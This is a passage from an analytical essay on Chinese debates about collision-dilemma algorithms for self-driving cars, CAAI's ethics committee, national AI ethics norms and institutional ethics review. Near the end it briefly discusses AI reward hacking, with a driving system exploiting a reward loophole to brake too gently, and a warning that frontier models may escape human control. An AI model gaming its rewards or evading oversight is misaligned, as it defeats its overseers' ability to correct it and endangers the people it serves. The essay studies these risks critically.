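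Li Dashan would have the car brake for the child. He draws on the philosopher Rebecca Davnall, who argues that braking in a straight line carries the least risk when information is limited and no other vehicle is involved. Braking makes any impact less severe, a sharp turn reduces the tyres' grip, and the car seldom has enough information to be sure that turning will do less harm. He allows exceptions, since a good driver would turn to avoid hitting a huge lorry head-on. He would also ask why the car was doing 50 km/h past parked cars. In a similar puzzle about a pedestrian at a tunnel entrance, he points out that signs tell drivers to slow down a kilometre beforehand, so a car that arrives too fast has already failed as a driver.

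One of his targets is the "Rawlsian algorithm" of Derek Leben, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted institutions to favour the worst-off. The algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, finds the lowest chance in each case, and picks the manoeuvre for which that lowest chance is highest. Li Dashan illustrates it with these figures:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger survives | Pedestrian survives | Lower chance |
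|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The car turns right, and the passenger's chance of survival falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Li Dashan doubts that passengers would accept this once they had thought about it. The case of the child and the cyclist raises a different problem. Suppose braking gives the child a 0.80 chance of survival and leaves the cyclist unharmed, while swerving saves the child and gives the cyclist a 0.75 chance. The algorithm brakes, but it would swerve if the cyclist's chance were 0.85. A car is unlikely to be able to tell 0.75 from 0.85 in a fraction of a second, so although the rule looks exact, its choice would in practice depend on estimation error.

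Luo and Mei reply that first-order algorithms are merely law and engineering, and that calling them moral evades the issue. Better sensors will reduce accidents but not end them, especially while people and machines share the roads. A car with no rule for the remaining accidents will still do something, and its makers will have decided in advance to leave it without guidance. Li Dashan points out that human drivers also respond to dilemmas at random. Luo and Mei answer that people tolerate this in humans but expect more certainty from the machines that replace them.

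They want the government to fix one standard for the whole industry, after wide public discussion, with four principles in strict order:

1. Everyone has an equal right to life.
2. People who obey traffic rules take priority over those who don't.
3. The car should do the least harm.
4. If the harm is equal, it should keep to its route.

Under the first principle, the child gets no priority for being young. If the child broke a traffic rule by running out, the second principle protects the cyclist, and the car brakes in its lane. If the child was on a crossing and had the right of way, the car compares the likely injuries and takes the less harmful course. If the harm is equal, it stays in its lane.

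The second principle is the weakest of the four. Luo and Mei defend it partly as an incentive to obey the law, but a five-year-old chasing a ball doesn't respond to incentives. The principle also takes priority over the number of people harmed, so they accept that a car should hit a larger group of rule-breakers to spare a smaller group of law-abiding people. Under this principle, the car would hit five small children in the road to spare one law-abiding cyclist.

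Criminal law offers a better reason for protecting the cyclist. Cai Mengjian (2022), in *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析* ("Criminal-law justification in autonomous driving's collision dilemmas"), argues that killing an innocent road user to escape a danger does not count as necessity, whereas killing the person who created the danger can. The cyclist is protected because they have no part in the emergency until the car brings it to them, whether or not anyone else deserves the harm. Cai also expects a car's users to bear some of the risk, so a car that could save the child by scraping along a wall should probably do so, even if this bruises its passengers.

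Li Dashan has two replies to the plan for a government standard. He argues that majority decisions suit questions of welfare but not questions of who lives. He also argues that programmers would struggle to define when the rule applies, because a dilemma arises only when every other option has gone, and a car can't easily establish that. This second reply is stronger against a special emergency mode than against weights that operate all the time, and he doesn't fully answer the suggestion that a planner could give pedestrians more weight than the car's own stability. Luo and Mei are right that any car on the road has some policy for these cases, even if nobody wrote it down. Still, both sides would have the car brake and stay in its lane in the case of a child who has run out unlawfully and a cyclist who is riding properly.

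### Driving as the locals do

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, thinks the debate is too abstract. In *人工智能必须考虑风土性因素* ("AI must take account of *fengtu* factors"), Xu (2023) uses *fengtu*, a term developed by the Japanese philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō, for the natural and human surroundings that shape how people act. Drivers in a given place share unspoken habits for handling emergencies, and Xu wants cars to reflect them, partly because laws that fit local habits are cheaper to enforce.

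Xu cites the Moral Machine, an online survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that collected about 40 million decisions about imaginary crashes. Xu says respondents in the Eastern group of countries cared less about how many people died and more about whether those people had obeyed traffic law, while Western respondents leaned towards doing nothing. Xu therefore criticises Germany's 2017 ethics guidelines, which rank human life above animals and property and forbid cars to sort possible victims by age, sex or condition. Xu suggests that some communities might not agree that a car should wreck an important shrine to save a boy who has run across the road.

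Xu's position is the closest in this debate to Li Deyi's benchmark driver. Li expected to adapt a Beijing car to Tianjin by swapping its memory, and local emergency habits could be transferred the same way. But Xu also considers how a car should revise what it has learned when people's behaviour changes, which Li does not address. Xu favours a reasoning system designed by Pei Wang, which attaches an adjustable weight to each piece of knowledge. A car in an area with yaks would start with a strong rule to avoid them, and would weaken that rule if it detected that local drivers had stopped doing so.

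The Moral Machine recorded what people chose on a screen without time pressure, which may differ from what they would do at the wheel. Xu partly meets this objection by calling for a Chinese survey, broken down by region, that could use interactive simulations to record how people respond as an emergency unfolds. Xu also answers the charge of relativism by arguing that trolley cases involve scarcity rather than hatred of any group, and that the aim is to build useful products.

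This doesn't remove the worry. Xu observes that a driver can often judge people's social standing from their age and clothes, and complains that the German rules would make a car discard such information. Many readers will see that as a good reason to have the rules. Xu's practical objection, that a car without these details might stall and cause a worse accident, is also weak, because a car can brake without knowing anything about the people in front of it. A survey of habits would be very useful for predicting what other drivers will do, but it can't show that a common habit is a good one.

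### Leaving the choice to people

Chen and Liu, law scholars at Nankai University, object to any algorithm that weighs lives. They argue that human lives have no ranking, and that a machine that picks a victim exercises a power to kill that is controversial even in war. They also say humans must remain the final decision-makers, and the program should act only when passengers and operators have tried every way of intervening. They imagine a car with a passengers-first rule whose passenger is the father of the boy in the road. The car saves the father and kills his son, even though the father would rather die.

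They accept that an operator owes its passengers special care because it has a contract to carry them. That duty requires every reasonable effort, but it does not extend to steering at a pedestrian. If the car cannot save both, they say, the operator is not negligent merely because the passenger dies. They also say the program should protect occupants as far as possible, presumably by any method except aiming the car at someone else.

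Luo and Mei's argument against passenger priority is persuasive, but their demand for human control doesn't fit the vehicles they mainly discuss, L4 and L5 cars with nobody at the controls. At 50 km/h the car reaches the child in about 1.4 seconds. A passenger looking at a phone can't take in the scene and choose in that time, and a remote operator would hardly do better. Realistically, people can exercise control only beforehand, by deciding what the car will do. The father could then save his son only by choosing a setting before the journey, but Luo and Mei reject such personal settings because they expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each buyer chooses self-protection and everyone is worse off.

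## Norms and standards in CAAI and in national policy

If letting buyers choose their own settings leaves everyone worse off, someone has to write rules that bind every carmaker. CAAI began work on ethical guidelines for AI in 2018, while Li was its president, and a national committee issued governance principles in 2019.

### CAAI's ethics committee

In 2018 CAAI appointed Chen Xiaoping, who directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, to set up an ethics committee and draft guidelines. Chen described the plan in Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019). The committee would first study data services, medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and robots that care for old people. It would then publish its research and submit a draft to policy-makers, which Chen expected to take quite a while.

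Sources differ on when the committee began. Xinhua reported in January 2019 that CAAI had already set it up, and the South China Morning Post's *China’s top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines* dates the committee's first conference to 2018. Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the current state of AI ethics research in China"), gives the founding date as 26 May 2019, but also cites a December 2019 article that described Chen as director of a committee "in preparation" (筹). These dates probably mark different steps: Chen received the task and held a first meeting in 2018, CAAI launched the committee publicly on 26 May 2019, and some formality remained unfinished at the end of that year. May 2019 is the best date for the founding.

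Li spoke about the committee that same month at the Global AI Technology Conference in Nanjing. According to a one-sentence paraphrase in Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), he had great expectations of the committee and expected contributions from overseas experts. In the same report, Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft, said that he and Wendell Wallach of Yale wanted the United States and Europe to cooperate more with China on AI ethics.

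Li welcomed the committee as president, but the ideas behind CAAI's project are Chen's. The report records no view of Li's on what the guidelines should contain. Li's few other remarks on rules concern the driving automation levels and how new traffic rules affect responsibility.

### Chen Xiaoping's three levels

Chen wanted the guidelines to work on three levels. The top level is the basic mission of AI, which should stay the same for a long time. The middle level consists of ethical rules that follow from the mission. The bottom level consists of compulsory codes for particular applications, including technical norms, product standards and industry regulation.

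For a driverless bus, the mission might be to improve people's lives, a rule might put the safety of people in the street ahead of punctuality, and a code might set a maximum speed for passing an occupied stop. Only the code would help a court much in deciding whether a bus that had learned to pass the stop slightly too fast was defective.

Chen also told Xinhua that ethics should maximise benefits, especially by helping to solve major social problems, while reducing risks. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* records him developing the point at a forum that CAAI's committee co-hosted in Hangzhou. In the system Chen associates with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, companies innovate where they can make money. Adding ethical constraints to that system can deal with unfair algorithms or insecure data, but it will not produce care for old people where such care is unprofitable.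 Chen therefore wants innovation that combines market and non-market factors for the sake of public justice.

This usefully corrects an ethics concerned only with avoiding harm, under which a company that never builds a bus for a poor district has done nothing wrong. But Chen's scheme doesn't say what to do when something that benefits many people puts a few at risk. According to Hou, he also argued that slowing an industry because it has problems only delays solving them. That may be true of faults that engineers can discover only through use, but it doesn't help a person hit by a faulty bus.

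Chen treats research and its direct results as usually value-neutral and products as value-laden, so he wants them regulated separately. This distinction fits Li's machines badly, because a driving brain that keeps learning on the road is a product that continues to develop in use. Its developer can't treat that learning as value-neutral while the car is carrying passengers.

Li distinguishes machines from people by saying that machines have no emotions. Chen, as Hou reports, noticed that people who met his humanoid robot Jia Jia felt it was neither a person nor a thing, and he expects that some people will not care whether a robot's emotions are real. If Chen is right, Li's distinction could be correct and still have little effect on how people treat machines.

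It is unclear what the committee achieved. Hou, whose survey runs to January 2021, could not confirm any concrete results. The committee was still active, however, when it co-hosted the Hangzhou forum, the third in an annual series.

### The national principles and norms

The science ministry set up a separate national committee on AI governance in 2019. On 17 June, three weeks after CAAI's launch, the national committee issued principles for "responsible AI" under eight headings: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, privacy, security and control, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. "Shared responsibility" implies that several parties must answer for what AI does, but it does not divide the responsibility among them.

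Chen had planned long studies before any draft, and these can hardly have been finished when the principles came out, so the dates are weak evidence that CAAI influenced the principles. Neither Hou nor Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* ("AI ethics principles and governance technology in China"), credits Li or CAAI's committee with contributing to the principles.

The national committee went into more detail in *新一代人工智能伦理规范* ("Ethical norms for new-generation AI"), issued on 25 September 2021. The document sets six basic requirements: to improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. It also sets eighteen specific requirements, five for managing AI, four for research and development, four for supply and five for use.

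The clause on responsibility begins 坚持人类是最终责任主体, or "uphold that humans are the ultimate bearers of responsibility". It also calls for a system of accountability and clear responsibilities for all stakeholders, who are not to evade review. Because human responsibility is "ultimate", an inquiry cannot end with "the algorithm decided". The clause doesn't identify which humans are responsible, but the norms apply to companies and institutions as well as individuals, so a firm can presumably be the responsible party.

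The norms contain no penalties. In Chen's terms they belong to the middle level, and someone still has to write the codes. Article 24 invites learned societies and others to draw up more specific norms, work that CAAI had given its committee three years earlier.

### Ethics review inside institutions

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other bodies published a draft regulation, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). It makes universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own AI work. Those with the means must set up an ethics committee that includes experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. Others can send their projects to an outside service centre.

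A project leader submits the plan, the data sources, an explanation of how the algorithm works and an assessment of risks, including misuse. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members meet to consider the application, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It reviews approved projects again, generally within a year, and may suspend or stop them if the risks have changed.

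Under the draft, reviewers should also check that developers keep logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, so that investigators can find the stage at which something went wrong and determine who was responsible. For the bus that brakes late, good logs might show whether the habit came from the benchmark driver's lessons or from later experience on the road, which would help the operator recover its money from the developer. But a log of what a neural network did doesn't explain why, and Wu, Huang and Gong found little research in 2020 on tracing the history of AI systems.

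Zhu Yue (2025), in the *Xinmin Evening News*, contrasts the draft with the European Union's AI Act. In Zhu's reading, the European law ranks legal rules above ethical principles and creates no comparable ethics review, whereas the Chinese draft makes ethics and law reinforce each other. Zhu thinks this could serve as a model for other countries. But a company's committee judges its own employer's products. Under the draft, institutions are to ensure that committees work independently, but a committee that depends on the company for staff and money may find it hard to refuse a profitable project.

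The final version offers a partial remedy, since it requires outside experts to re-examine three kinds of project after the first review, according to *China Electronics News* (中国电子报). One is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health, which seems to include a driving brain. Follow-up reviews of such projects generally take place at least every six months.

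Ten government departments adopted the final version as a trial regulation on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and the industry ministry announced it on 3 April. In May, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the ministry was starting a pilot in provincial-level regions that already host national pilot zones for AI.

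### Li's positions beside the national texts

| Matter | Li | National texts |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The manufacturer answers for the vehicle's quality, and the person responsible for the vehicle answers for accidents | Humans are ultimately responsible, and stakeholders need clearly assigned duties |
| Human control | A person must be able to intervene, and people set the machine's goals | People may refuse an AI service, leave it or halt the system at any time |
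| Explainability | Deep learning lacks it | Developers should improve it and work towards systems that others can audit and trace |
| Learning after release | The driving brain continues to learn by itself | Reviewers return to approved projects at set intervals |
| Privacy | No stated position | Informed consent and lawful handling of personal data |
| Bias | No stated position | Ethical review of data collection and algorithms |

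Li and the national committee agree most clearly that people are responsible for what machines do. The norms include no argument for this, while Li's writings contain part of one, based on the machine's lack of consciousness. Dai Yibin, a philosopher at Shanghai University writing on the same page as Zhu, supplies the step Li leaves out: a moral agent must have mental states, and robots cannot have them. But Hou cites another Chinese philosopher, Wu Tongli, who would recognise an AI as a moral agent if it could judge situations independently and adjust its rules to them.

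Hou reports a distinction from the philosopher Duan Weiwen that is more useful in practice than either view. Duan separates responsibility for controlling an artificial agent from responsibility for designing it. Li and Zheng's division between the person responsible for the vehicle and its manufacturer is close to this, and it makes the norms' demand for clearly assigned duties somewhat more specific.

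The agreement on human control is weaker than it appears. The norms give people the right to halt a system at any time. If the sick driver in Li and Zheng's example became confused and halted the car on the way to hospital, the result could be fatal. A passenger who stopped a driverless bus in a tunnel would endanger everyone on board. A sensible code would require the system to respond to a halt command by stopping at the nearest safe place.

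Li does not discuss privacy, which is a serious omission because he wants to swap memories between driving brains. If a memory contains recordings of passengers' journeys or pedestrians' faces, swapping it gives personal information to another operator. The norms require informed consent for collecting such data. A developer could remove the personal details before copying the memory, but would have to plan for this at the design stage.

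The benchmark driver could introduce bias. A driver who gives way to pedestrians but squeezes past delivery riders would teach the car to do the same, and observers used to that behaviour might pass the car in Li's embodied Turing test. The norms require data to be reviewed for bias, so a developer would have to compare how the car treats different road users before releasing it.

### Optimism and the fear of losing control

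In the 2016 interview with Zhejiang Online, Li called that year the first year of AI and said the next 15 to 20 years would be the age of AI. He expected AI to develop far faster than people thought and to change most people's lives, most industries and even some countries. He quoted President Xi Jinping's remark that the new technological revolution was one of the hardest uncertainties to control, and that it was an opportunity for those who seized it and a challenge for those who didn't.

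Ten years later, Qing Yuan (2026) warned of a different danger in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website republished this part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

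The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan spends more space on the gap between rich and poor countries, slow and fragmented rule-making, and export controls. Qing Yuan also wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The essay's view on the value of developing AI quickly is close to Li's.

Li and Qing Yuan differ over whether human control of AI is secure. Li expects symbiosis even with machines that outthink people, and adapts Fei Xiaotong's maxim about cultures to describe it. Qing Yuan applies the same maxim only to human civilisations. For AI, the essay instead repeats a phrase from the 2021 norms word for word, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"). The phrase follows a user's right to refuse or halt a service in the norms, while the essay includes it in a plan for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

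In 2019 Chen took a position between the two. He thought AI could not come to rule humanity in the near term, and said no AI expert had predicted it, but he wanted scientists to study the long-term risk objectively.

A machine can pursue the wrong goal without wanting anything, so Li could not answer Qing Yuan's worry by saying that machines have no desires and take their goals from people. Wu, Huang and Gong describe how an AI agent trained by rewards can exploit a loophole in the reward process to score higher than its designers intended. A driving brain rewarded for a smooth ride could, for example, learn to brake too gently. Its teachers might catch the fault on a test track, but a system faster and more capable than its teachers would be harder to correct. Li himself quotes Wiener on the same danger, that of machines too fast to interrupt, but he has not explained how "mission alignment"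 would prevent it.
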